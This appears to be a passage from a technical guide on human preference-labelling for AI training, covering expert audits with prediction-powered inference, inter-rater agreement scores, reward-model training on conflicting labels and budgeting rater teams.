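Unaudited items keep their predicted label. In the full method, a model trained on the other expert labels makes the prediction, but in a simple case the rater's label can be used instead. Here each item had a 4% chance of selection, so each audited item represents 25 items. If the raters chose the new model and the expert chose the old one, the corrected label is 1 + 25 × (0 − 1) = −24. In the opposite case, it is 25. The average over all items is (6,200 − 40 × 25 + 8 × 25)/10,000, which is again 0.54.

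This version is convenient when items have different chances of selection, as in a sample that concentrates on suspicious labels, because the developer divides by each item's chance. Egami and colleagues also show that even highly accurate labels need the correction. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, the usual 95% intervals from a regression contained the true value only 40% of the time.

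A corrected label of −24 doesn't show which answer is better. The method doesn't repair the dataset, so a developer who wants better training data still has to fix the cause and relabel. It works for averages and for regressions, which relate the labels to features such as the topic. Extending it to reward models is harder, because the standard guarantees require a training objective with a single lowest point, which large neural networks don't have. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) lists free software for averages and regressions, including ppi_py for Python and dsl for R.

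### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the audited items represent the rest. If experts rate only the items on which raters disagreed, no formula can recover the mistakes in the unanimous ones. The same problem arises when the items change, so an audit from March is of little use for a model released in June whose answers mislead raters in a new way. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows with housing data that when the missing labels differed systematically from the available ones, every method tested gave biased estimates, including using only the expert labels.

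Song and colleagues also warn against using the same data both to improve the cheap labels and to measure their error. Suppose the developer trains its raters on the 400 audited items, has them rate everything again and calculates the correction from the same 400. The raters will do better on the items they have studied than on the others, so the correction will be too small and the interval too narrow.

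Revising a guideline causes a similar problem. A developer who tries five drafts on the audited items and keeps the best will tend to pick one that scored well on them partly by luck. Fang and colleagues describe this problem for prompts given to language models, and suggest splitting the expert labels, with 10–20% for trying out ideas, 40–60% for choosing among the finished drafts and 20–30% for measuring how good the chosen draft is.

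Cheap labels can also be too inaccurate to improve the estimate. In the example, raters and experts disagreed on 12% of items. If they disagreed on more than about a quarter, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one from the experts' labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting the raters' labels, with the weight estimated from the audited items. The raters favoured the new model slightly less on the audited items (61%) than on all of them (62%), so the audited items probably happened to be slightly unfavourable to it. The basic method adds this full one-point difference to the experts' 53%, giving 54%. With a weight of about 0.75, *PPI++* adds about three-quarters of a point, giving 53.8%.

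The weight is uncertain when there are few expert labels. Mani and colleagues calculated that, for measurements that follow a bell curve, weighting helps only if the correlation between cheap and expert labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert labels. This threshold is 0.14 for 50 expert labels and 0.05 for 400. The correlation in most audits of ordinary size will easily exceed it, but a developer with a dozen expert labels may get a better estimate from those labels alone.

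### When the experts are wrong too

All these methods treat the expert's label as the truth. If it isn't, the correction moves the estimate towards the expert's opinion, and extra expert labels only make the developer more confident in that opinion.

An expert's random mistakes make the raters look worse than they are. With two possible labels, if the raters are wrong on 10% of items and the expert is independently wrong on 3%, they will disagree on 12.4%. Mistakes that the expert shares with the raters have the opposite effect. Suppose the invented team's majority is wrong on 11% of items, and the expert makes the same mistake on 3% of items because she also prefers long answers. If she is right about everything else, the audit will show an error rate of 8%.

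Experts can also share mistakes with each other. Two pharmacists may both prefer the answer with more technical detail, even though the user can't follow it, and the developer would then record the raters' choice as an error. This could explain some of the reversals in Jha's study. To make such mistakes less likely, the two experts should have different backgrounds, and a project for the general public could have some users judge the items on which experts and raters differ.

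Experts disagree considerably on subjective tasks. Kumar and colleagues had three communication experts judge 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support, using 21 questions such as whether the supporter gave advice or showed understanding. Agreement, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across the questions, with a median of 0.58. Experts agreed fairly well about visible behaviour, such as giving practical advice (0.77), but much less about whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29).

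In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a similar study of emotional support from language models, agreement between two experts was 0.80 on one quality and only 0.40 on another. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats such disagreement as something researchers should study, as well as a problem with the data. It extends an argument others had made about ordinary raters to experts: a majority vote can erase real differences of opinion.

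A single expert's verdict is a weak standard for a project that compares condolence letters. Kumar and colleagues instead used the experts' agreement with each other as the benchmark. If two experts agree on 85% of items and the raters agree with each expert on 84%, the raters are doing about as well as another expert would, and most of the 16% disagreement is probably not due to rater error.

Kumar and colleagues also found signs that difficult questions were not the only reason crowdworkers differed from experts. A language model tended to agree with the experts on the questions where the experts agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.67), but for crowdworkers the correlation was only 0.17. Crowdworkers therefore sometimes disagreed with the experts even on questions the experts found clear, and an audit is most useful on those questions.

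Developers also have to check that their experts have the relevant expertise. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who had described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowdworkers and 80.8% for local students with relevant training. The paper suggests that the recruitment platform's question about expertise hadn't made clear that it meant linguistics. A developer can avoid this by testing candidates on a few questions with known answers before relying on their corrections.

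### What it costs

For 10,000 items, the audit described above needs 385 labels from one expert and 100 from another. At 15 minutes each, that is about 120 hours, plus roughly 10 hours to resolve disagreements, compared with 4,170 hours of ordinary rating. Reliable public figures for what experts currently earn from this work don't seem to exist. If experts cost five times as much per hour as raters, the audit would add about 16% to the labour bill, and at ten times as much, 31%.

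Quick tasks are much cheaper to audit. Hakimi and colleagues paid crowdworkers £9 an hour and expected them to label 200 comments in that time. The whole study of 5,000 comments cost $416. At the same speed, the expert would take 36 minutes to label 120 comments, which would cost $120 even at $200 an hour. Auditing code is far more expensive. OpenAI's 138 problems required at least 828 reviews by experienced engineers, not counting the extra team's rechecks of flagged problems.

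The cost of an audit depends on the precision the developer wants and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, so audits suit large projects best. A project with 100,000 items can use the same 385 expert labels, which add only 2% to 3% to its total cost. A project with 1,000 items would need about 280 expert labels for the same precision, and might do better to have experts rate everything.

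## What happens to agreement scores and label consistency

Making raters more independent will probably lower agreement scores, even if the labels improve. Raters who share a blind spot give the same wrong labels to some items, and these matching errors raise their agreement score until the blind spot is removed.

### Why better raters can agree less

When there are two possible answers, two raters agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. In the invented team with the misleading guideline, any two raters are both right on 71.1% of items and both wrong on 11.1%, so they agree on 82.2%. As in the first section, this gives a kappa of 0.64 if they pick each answer half the time. Two equally accurate raters with independent errors are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on only 68% and their kappa is 0.36.

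More generally, if two raters are each wrong on a share p of items, and their errors have correlation r:

agreement = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − r)

Agreement rises when raters make fewer mistakes, and also when they make more of the same ones.

| Pair of raters, each right on 80% of items | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same misleading guideline | 71.1% | 11.1% | 82.2% | 0.64 |
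| Different teams, separate guidelines with a 3% overlap | 65.6% | 5.6% | 71.2% | 0.42 |
| Independent errors | 64.0% | 4.0% | 68.0% | 0.36 |

A vote of five independent raters is still more accurate than a vote of five raters who share errors (94.2% right, compared with 89.0%), so a buyer whose contract requires a kappa of at least 0.6 would accept the worse labels and reject the better ones. To pass, raters with independent errors would each have to be right on about 89% of items instead of 80%. A vendor can pass more cheaply by making its raters' mistakes more alike. If the independent raters saw the hypothetical model draft from the section on blind rating, their kappa would rise to 0.57 and their vote would get worse.

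Kappa also depends on how common each label is. For *BAIT* (2026), two annotators searched 50 news articles for passages that could trigger a reader's cognitive biases. One found the bandwagon effect in three articles and the other in four, and they agreed on 45 of the 50. Because both found it so rarely, they would be expected to agree on 87% of articles by chance, so their kappa was 0.23. Gwet's AC1, another agreement score that corrects for chance, is less distorted by rare labels. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports both scores for three annotators who sorted Danish benchmark items into two categories. Pairs of annotators agreed on 89% of items on average, which gave a kappa of 0.25 and an AC1 of 0.88.

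The same labels could pass or fail a contract that asks for "agreement of 0.6", depending on which agreement score is used. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing between the scores, relays advice to report a confidence interval, how the project assigned raters to items, and how common each label was. Preference projects can avoid the problem of rare labels by randomising which answer comes first, so that each position wins about half the time.

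### How much agreement instructions produce

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, measured how much agreement a detailed guideline creates. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group marked the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. The third made the same decision with only a short definition.

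| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help. People who received it disagreed about much the same posts as people who used their own judgment, which suggests they fell back on their own views. The detailed guidelines added about 20 percentage points of agreement, but the experiment did not test whether they made the labels more correct. Detailed guidelines that defined hatefulness differently might have produced just as much agreement on different labels.

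A project can also raise its agreement score without changing any labels, by dropping the ratings on which raters disagree most. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers, with two students per pair. Kappa was 0.43 when the students compared the two answers directly and 0.48 when they scored each answer separately. Dropping the 10% to 13% of ratings on which the two students were furthest apart raised kappa to 0.72 and 0.70, respectively.

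The same students judged the same answers in both formats, but the items they disagreed about most overlapped by only about a quarter. Most of the items a filter would discard in one format would have been kept in the other, so the dropped items were not simply impossible to judge.

### Paying and screening raters by agreement

AI laboratories and their vendors rarely publish their contracts, so outsiders can't tell how many require a minimum kappa. Most of the public evidence about how projects use agreement scores comes from academic research.

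For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Most of the interviewees who had managed teams tried to reach high agreement. Several acknowledged that high agreement doesn't make labels correct, but felt they needed it for others to accept their data. One interviewee's team was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts and decided to label longer stretches of text to increase agreement. It therefore counted a remark about a woman's sex life once even if lawyers had repeated it three times, although the repetition could have influenced the jury.

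Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated low agreement as a sign of bad work, then rejected large numbers of raters and refused to pay them. When many raters disagree, the more likely cause is an unclear instruction or an item that doesn't contain enough information, and replacing the raters fixes neither. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers in *The Consensus Trap* and found that workers in insecure jobs put pleasing the client ahead of giving their honest opinion to avoid losing money.

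Some screening by agreement is sensible because it catches people who aren't reading. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a project in which eight crowdworkers judged each Reddit post's stance on Brexit. Several prolific workers were clicking without reading, although their approval ratings on the platform had qualified them for the task. The researchers removed the labels of anyone who matched the majority of the other seven workers less than 25% of the time. Later they admitted only workers who had matched it at least half the time on 20 or more labels. *DynaSent* (2020), which collected sentiment labels for sentences, similarly dropped workers who disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time. The paper warns that this could introduce biases, since workers probably disagree with the majority for diverse reasons.

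Thresholds this low would rarely remove a careful rater with unusual views, but they also let some careless raters through. Most of the Reddit posts took neither side, so a worker who marked every post "neither" without reading it would have passed easily.

High agreement thresholds are more dangerous because they can exclude the most accurate raters. A rater who is right on every item would agree with each member of the invented team on 80% of items. The team's members agree with each other on 82%, so ranking everyone by agreement would put the perfect rater last.

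The same problem affects systems that use agreement to save money. *Minority Reports* (2025) proposes predicting which annotators will disagree with the majority and cancelling some of their assignments. In simulations on image labels, this removed 35% of the repeat labels and reproduced the original majority vote almost perfectly (F1 score of 0.997). But if the majority was wrong, the cheaper system reproduced the mistake. The company that labelled *AIMS.au* (2025), a dataset of corporate statements about modern slavery, had a third annotator correct the answers when the first two agreed too little. If the first two had misread an instruction in the same way, they would have agreed, and this rule would not have brought in the third.

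Agreement still carries some information. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), crowdworkers' labels generally matched the answer key less often when fewer workers had chosen them, as one would expect when many of the mistakes are random. The invented team's unanimous labels, by contrast, are wrong more often than its contested ones. A developer has to find out which pattern its own raters follow before it uses agreement to decide whom to trust.

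A rating pipeline can avoid paying raters for agreement. *ReportLogic* (2026), a test of the reasoning in AI-written research reports, used agreement as its main quality signal. But it set its 25 annotators' pay in advance, regardless of their labels, so they had no financial reason to guess each other's answers.

### Four checks to use instead

A single agreement score combines several things that a developer can measure separately. This table shows figures for the invented project whose two teams' blind spots overlap on 3% of items. The last row assumes that raters' other mistakes are momentary slips.

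| Check | Invented project | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within each team | 82% | Whether raters apply their guideline in the same way | Whether the guideline is right |
| Agreement between teams on shared items | 71% | Whether the teams have learned different habits | Which team is right, or what both get wrong |
| Accuracy on known-answer items | 80% | How often raters are right | Mistakes that are also in the answer key |
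| A rater's consistency on repeated items | 82% | How much of her disagreement is momentary | Whether her settled opinion is correct |

Agreement within each team should be the first check because it takes little effort and detects a badly trained team early. It is more useful if raters also record which rule they applied to each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. The guideline's author can then see whether two raters who disagree applied different rules or understood the same rule differently.

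Agreement can fall suddenly without anyone doing poor work. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that agreement dropped in a round when a new annotator joined two returning ones. Her AC1 scores with them were only 0.08 and 0.11. She may not have understood the task yet, or the other two may have settled on habits that the guidelines didn't explain. Items with known answers could help distinguish these explanations.

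Agreement between teams can only be interpreted alongside agreement within teams. If raters agree with their own team on 82% of items and with the other team on 71%, some difference between the teams probably explains the gap. If both figures are low, the likelier causes are careless raters, difficult items or real differences of opinion.

The developer should also compare how often each team uses each label. In the *BAIT* project, one annotator marked negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11, so they probably had different thresholds for it. If two teams have this problem, the shared statement should say where the threshold lies. But the developer shouldn't set a target for agreement between the teams, because they would reach it by becoming alike.

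**Accuracy on known-answer items** is the only one of the four measures that directly tests whether raters are right, so a contract should depend on it more than on the others. The answers have to come from people who don't share the raters' guideline. In their experiment on AI suggestions, Schroeder and colleagues checked whether raters understood the task by using four examples on which earlier raters had agreed strongly. Such questions test whether a new rater shares the existing consensus.

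*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favour their own answers, used a stronger test. Besides agreement and attention checks, it compared raters' labels with those of a separate, more expert team on 210 randomly chosen items. That sample is large enough to estimate an accuracy of 80% to within about five percentage points. But the experts had received extra training on the same guidelines, so the test would catch raters' slips better than mistakes in the guidelines.

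**Consistency on repeated items** is the least used check. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey that found that only 56 of more than 80,000 language-processing papers reported it. As in the pilot, the developer shows each rater some items twice, here a few weeks apart and mixed with new ones. There is no accepted rule for how long to wait, but the format should stay the same. When Dsouza and Kovatchev's students judged the same answers in two formats, they agreed with themselves only 60% of the time.

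When a rater agrees with her colleagues on only 70% of items, checking how often she makes the same choice on repeated items helps explain why. If she does so 95% of the time, she has a settled view that differs from theirs, and the developer should find out whether she knows something they don't. If she does so only 72% of the time, most of her disagreement is probably due to slips.

### Training a reward model on two teams' labels

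Lower agreement has a real cost when the labels go into training, since a reward model may receive opposite instructions about the same kind of answer. Suppose one team's guideline leads 90% of its raters to pick a padded answer over a short one, while the other team's raters pick the padded answer 30% of the time. The usual training method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, converts these percentages into gaps between two scores:

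P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

A model trained only on the first team's labels would score the padded answer 2.20 higher than the other answer, and one trained only on the second team's labels would score it 0.85 lower. With an equal mixture, raters pick the padded answer 60% of the time and the model scores it 0.41 higher, a mild preference that matches neither guideline. If the first team supplies three quarters of the labels, the gap is 1.10, so the developer's policy on padding depends on how many labels it bought from each team.

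Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Each answer has a fixed true value, and each rater sees that value plus a bias of her own. The difference between her biases for the two answers is an independent random draw for each comparison. Two teams with different guidelines break this assumption, because the raters on each team share a bias across thousands of items.

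Where somebody has already resolved a disagreement between the teams, the developer can train on the resolved label. It has several options for the unresolved disagreements.

**Averaging** means training on the majority label or on every rater's label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both on two public datasets of chatbot answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed about the better answer on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. In samples of these disputes, more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Reward models trained in the usual way clearly favored one answer on disputed pairs, much as they did on pairs where raters agreed, even when they had learned from every rater's label.

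**Modelling the spread** means predicting how much raters will differ as well as which answer they will prefer. Zhang and colleagues' version predicts an average score and a variance for each answer, and treats the gap between two answers' scores as a range of possible values. A gap under 0.5 counts as a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and above that as a strong one. Training adjusts the model's predictions to match the proportions of raters who chose each label. A simpler version predicts the share of raters who will give an answer each score from 1 to 5.

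The researchers tested all the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The table shows how often each model predicted raters' choices, and how well it separated strongly disputed pairs from the rest. On the second measure, random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Training method | Choices predicted, MultiPref | Choices predicted, HelpSteer2 | Disputes detected, MultiPref | Disputes detected, HelpSteer2 |
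|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 66.3% | 68.3% | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Every rater's label | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Average and variance | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Share giving each score | Not tested | 65.9% | Not tested | 0.648 |

Modelling the average and variance detected some disputes without making the model worse at predicting choices. The developer could leave disputed pairs out of training or treat them separately. But a score of about 0.6 is closer to guessing than to reliable detection, and the method can't find an error that all the raters share. The study also did not compare teams with different guidelines, so it is only indirect evidence for this design.

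Giving a reward model the guideline as an input would let it learn what each guideline rewards. The developer could then ask for scores under either one. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work that gave reward models extra context, but say that it relied on simulated disagreements. No published test seems to have used real teams and their guidelines. The model would also learn each guideline's mistakes. With only two guidelines to learn from, it might treat each text as little more than a team's name, and score unpredictably when given a corrected version.

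**Training a separate reward model for each team** keeps the contradictory labels apart, and a disagreement between the models can flag an answer for checking. However, each model has only part of the data, and the developer still has to decide which model to follow. The closest result comes from research cited by Dsouza and Kovatchev, in which several reward models learned to distinguish users with different preferences and did 10–25% better than existing approaches. Zhang and colleagues class this research as using simulated disagreements.

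Before choosing, the developer needs to know whether its raters hold different but reasonable views or are confused by the same items. Chew and colleagues propose a test in which raters explain their labels, then judge whether each other's labels and explanations make sense. If approval depends mostly on the item, each item probably has one right answer and some items are hard. If the same raters keep approving each other's explanations whatever the item, they probably interpret the task differently from other raters, and averaging all the labels would hide the difference.

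### When one guideline is the right choice

Sometimes the rule itself defines the right answer. If a company decides that its chatbot must never recommend a dose of prescription medicine, a rater who prefers an answer with the correct dose has made a mistake, even if a pharmacist would agree with her. A second guideline that allowed such answers would only add wrong labels.

Röttger and colleagues argue for enforcing one view in content moderation, where a social media company needs a model that applies its own policy consistently. Facebook's moderators, for example, had 300 pages of guidelines, according to documents that a whistleblower leaked in 2021. Here, disagreement means that somebody has misapplied the guideline or that the guideline is unclear, and agreement is a useful though imperfect measure of quality. A written guideline also lets outsiders see and criticise the belief behind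 the labels. Röttger and colleagues warn that projects which neither enforce one view nor deliberately collect several end up with data that serves neither purpose well. A project that uses two guidelines without a clear shared statement runs this risk.

Raters can still misread a correct rule. If every example of a forbidden answer mentions antibiotics, raters may all allow an answer that gives a dose of prescription painkillers. Röttger and colleagues accept that no guideline covers every case and that raters' implicit biases can persist, and they recommend a varied group of raters even when everyone applies one rule. The developer can also keep the rule fixed and have two trainers explain it to separate teams, using different examples. When the teams disagree, the people who wrote the policy can say which reading they meant.

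## Choosing a combination for a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget can hire more raters for one team or set up another team. The better choice depends on what each costs and on how often raters make the same mistakes, within a team and between teams.

### What a rating costs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how fewer than 20 trained people rated answers for a set of reward models, puts the cost of one comparison at $0.10 to $0.70. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues divided an earlier project's payments to crowdworkers by the size of its dataset and got $1.30 to $1.55 per comparison for labour alone. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, assume $100 each for training examples that often need an expert, though they say their estimates could be off by a factor of ten.

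Much of the spread probably comes from how long the work takes. Raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) needed a little under a minute to make a simple choice, and about six minutes if they then explained their reasoning. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took 419 seconds to compare two long answers to a difficult request. At $24 an hour, the quick choice would cost about $0.38 and the slow comparison $2.79. The example below uses $2, which pays for five minutes at that wage.

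The cost of setting up a team doesn't seem to be public, so the $40,000 in the example is invented. It covers the guideline's author, the training, the coordinator's time and the early labels that the developer throws away. A vendor's first invoice may understate this cost, because Lambert writes that vendors often discount the first batches to win customers.

### The best number of raters per team

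Let c_T be the cost of setting up a team divided by the number of items, c_R the cost of one rating, and B the budget per item. Each team of n raters costs c_T + n × c_R per item, so the budget buys B / (c_T + n × c_R) teams. Putting that number into the earlier formula for several teams gives:

relative variance = r_b + [(r_w − r_b) + (1 − r_w)/n] × (c_T + n × c_R) / B

As before, r_w is the error correlation between teammates and r_b the correlation between raters on different teams. When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on n. The term n × c_R × (r_w − r_b) grows with n, because the developer is paying for raters who repeat their teammates' mistakes. The term c_T × (1 − r_w)/n shrinks, because more ratings share the set-up cost. The product of these two terms is the same for every n, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at:

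n = √[(c_T / c_R) × (1 − r_w) / (r_w − r_b)]

Survey statisticians have long used a version of this formula. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) applies it to surveys in developing countries, where interviewers visit a small area, list its households and question several women. In eight countries, adding an area cost between 10 and 52 times as much as adding an interview. Answers from women in the same area had an average correlation of only 0.06, so at a cost ratio of 20 to 25 the best number was 18 to 20 women per area. This version has no r_b because it assumes that answers from different areas are uncorrelated.

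Rating teams should be much smaller than the groups of neighbours interviewed in surveys. Mistakes may be far more correlated among raters who share a guideline than answers are among neighbours, and a large project spreads the cost of setting up each team over many items.

### A budget of $16 per item

Suppose a developer has $160,000 to rate 10,000 items. Each team costs $40,000 to set up, or $4 per item, and each rating costs $2. The correlation is 0.44 within a team and 0.10 between teams, as in the invented example of two teams whose guidelines misled raters on the same 3% of items. The formula gives √(2 × 0.56/0.34), or about 1.8 raters per team.

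The developer can therefore afford either two teams of two or one team of six. The two teams give only four ratings per item, but those are equivalent to ratings from 2.4 independent raters, compared with 1.9 for the team of six.

| Arrangement | Cost per item, 10,000 items | Cost per item, 100,000 items | Worth in independent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team of six | $16.00 | $12.40 | 1.9 |
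| Two teams of two | $16.00 | $8.80 | 2.4 |
| Two teams of three | $20.00 | $12.80 | 2.7 |
| Three teams of two | $24.00 | $13.20 | 3.3 |
| Six teams of one | $36.00 | $14.40 | 4.0 |

With 100,000 items, the set-up cost falls to $0.40 per item and the formula gives 0.6 raters per team. Since a team needs at least one person, the best arrangement in theory is six teams of one. This would require six authors whose guidelines mislead raters on mostly different items, and nobody knows whether six such authors exist. With one rater per team, the developer also can't measure the correlation within a team, or separate the effect of a rater's habits from the effect of her guideline. Two or three teams with at least two raters each are more sensible.

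Rounding the formula's answer to a whole number adds little to the cost. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* includes a medical example in which recruiting a patient costs six times as much as taking a measurement. The formula gives 3.74 measurements per patient. The study would cost 8,640 units with three measurements per patient, 8,400 with four and 8,580 with five.

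A developer with 1,000 items and $16 per item couldn't pay to set up even one team, and might consider AI-generated labels instead. Banerjee and colleagues trained three small models on human or AI-made preference data and found that the AI-made data did at least as well at every matched budget up to $1,000. Human data did better only at $13,000, for two of the three models, and on general helpfulness but not on summaries. But a single model chose the preferred answer in every AI-made pair, so any bias it had would affect the whole dataset. Another AI model judged the results and could have had the same bias.

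### When a second team isn't worth paying for

As r_b approaches r_w, the formula's denominator approaches zero and the best number of raters per team grows without limit. A single team is then best, because a second team would repeat the first one's mistakes. The next table keeps the 10,000 items and the $16 budget and changes only r_b.

| Correlation between teams (r_b) | Best raters per team | Two teams of two are worth | One team of six is worth |
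|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.20 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.30 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.40 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.44 | No limit | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The second team is no longer worth its cost once r_b reaches about 0.35. Researchers have measured both correlations for AI judges, and their r_b is close to that limit. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled shopping products, the average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. With those values, two teams of two would be worth 1.8 independent raters and one team of six 1.6, a gain of about a tenth. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth only 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors. People with separately written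 guidelines may differ more than AI models do, but no one has measured this.

Before a pilot, the developer has to guess r_b. Candel and van Breukelen (2026), in *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials*, face the same problem in planning trials of group therapy, where the best group size depends on a correlation that is unknown in advance. They set a plausible range for each unknown and choose the design that does best under the worst values in the range. Here the worst value is the highest plausible r_b. Two teams are the safer choice if the developer is confident that r_b is below 0.30, but one team is safer if it could be 0.40. Candel and van Breukelen acknowledge that this approach can give too much weight to an unlikely scenario, so a developer who follows it may miss a probable gain.

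### Adding the cost of disagreements

The formula leaves out the person who resolves disagreements. Suppose she earns $48 an hour, twice a rater's wage, and spends 15 minutes on each dispute, which costs $12. Two teams of two would split two against two on 15.9% of items, so she adds an average of $1.91 per item. If she is right four times in five, 90.5% of the final labels are correct, compared with 89.0% for one team of six.

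If the developer doesn't pay a resolver and breaks ties with a coin flip, only 85.7% of the four-person team's labels are correct. The team of six then does better, even though it scores lower on the formula. The formula describes the precision of an average, but votes among four people often tie, and averaging them doesn't break the tie. To match the team of six, the team of four needs a resolver who is right on at least 71% of ties.

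Adding a third rater to each team lets every team reach its own verdict. This costs more, but it makes better use of the separate guidelines.

| Arrangement, 10,000 items | Set-up and ratings | Resolver or audit | Total per item | Labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team of six | $16.00 | None | $16.00 | 89.0% |
| One team of nine | $22.00 | None | $22.00 | 89.9% |
| Two teams of two | $16.00 | $1.91 | $17.91 | 90.5% |
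| Two teams of three | $20.00 | $2.28 | $22.28 | 92.6% |
| One team of five, with an audit that improves the guideline | $14.00 | $1.56 | $15.56 | 92.9% |

The combination in the last row is the cheapest and the most accurate, but it optimistically assumes that the developer audits early and then rewrites the guideline so that it misleads raters on 6% of items instead of 10%. If the new guideline still misleads them on 8%, 90.9% of the labels are right, and if the audit leads to no improvement, that share stays at 89.0%. The 385-item audit described earlier takes about 130 hours, or $15,600 if experts earn five times as much as raters. The row leaves out the cost of redoing earlier ratings.

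The second team becomes more attractive as the number of items grows. With about 47,000 items or more, two teams of three and a resolver fit within $16 per item.

Projects differ widely in how many items need a resolver. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), two people checked each step of a model's reasoning. If they disagreed on any step, the whole response went to another annotator, which happened for 31.7% of responses. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a senior researcher saw an item in the final stage only if three raters all chose different labels, which happened for 4.2% of items. At $12 per dispute, the first rule would cost $3.80 per item and the second $0.50. Under the cheaper rule, the majority label stands for all other items, even when most of the raters have made the same mistake.

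Breast screening is a poor guide to this cost. de Vries and colleagues found that about 9 more women in 1,000 went to arbitration for each drop of 0.1 in kappa. In a task where raters choose each of two answers half the time, two raters disagree on 50 more items in 1,000 for the same drop. Disputes in screening are also less likely to reveal a mistake. In the Dutch programme that Coolen and colleagues studied, the second radiologist recalled 612 women whom the first had not, and 82 of them had cancer. In the invented project with two teams of three, the first team is wrong in about half of the disputes.

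### More items or more ratings

The developer can also cover more items on the same budget by rating most of them only once. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated this choice with three sets of emotion labels, where the aim was to predict how a whole panel would label each item. Spreading the ratings over many items beat concentrating them on a few at all 15 budgets tested, and the advantage was statistically significant at 14.

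*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion for a different purpose. When the aim is to compare two AI models and get the same result if the test is repeated, it can be better to spend a fixed budget on fewer items with as many as 100 responses each. Neither study separated shared errors from random ones.

A developer collecting training data could give most items only one or two ratings, which leaves money to rate a wider variety of items, and send a random sample to every team to see which mistakes the teams share.

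### The five designs compared

The evidence column covers whether a design makes raters' errors more independent or, for the audit, whether it finds shared errors. The numbers come from the studies and invented examples in earlier sections.

| Design | Source of error attacked | Strength of the evidence | Effect on throughput | Effect on agreement scores | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
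| Separate teams and guidelines | Misleading rules and examples | Moderate for software, untested on raters | Resolving disputes adds about 10% to the hours, and set-up takes longer | Lower between teams (71% against 82% within them in the example) | Both authors make the same assumptions |
| Several vendors | Habits from one firm's recruitment and training | Weak, because studies compare quality and not shared errors | More calibration and contract work | Probably lower between vendors | Vendors share a guideline, test items or workers |
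| Blind rating | Model drafts and other people's ratings | Strongest, with a direct experiment on raters and large screening studies | Gives up any time that drafts save (2% to 12% for translators) | Lower | Raters secretly consult the same chatbot |
| Raters assigned to disagree | Going along with the expected answer | Moderate for group decisions, untested for rating errors | Adds 6% to the hours for a fifth of the items, 32% for all of them | Lower if the contrarian votes, unchanged if she doesn't | Challenges overturn right labels |
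| Expert audit | Lack of knowledge, and any mistake the expert doesn't share | Strong for the sampling method, a few cases for finding shared errors | Adds about 3% to the hours, at a higher wage | None directly | The expert shares the mistake, or sees only contested items |

### An order of adoption

The cheapest changes should come first, and each step below also makes the next one easier to interpret. This order is a judgment that no study has tested.

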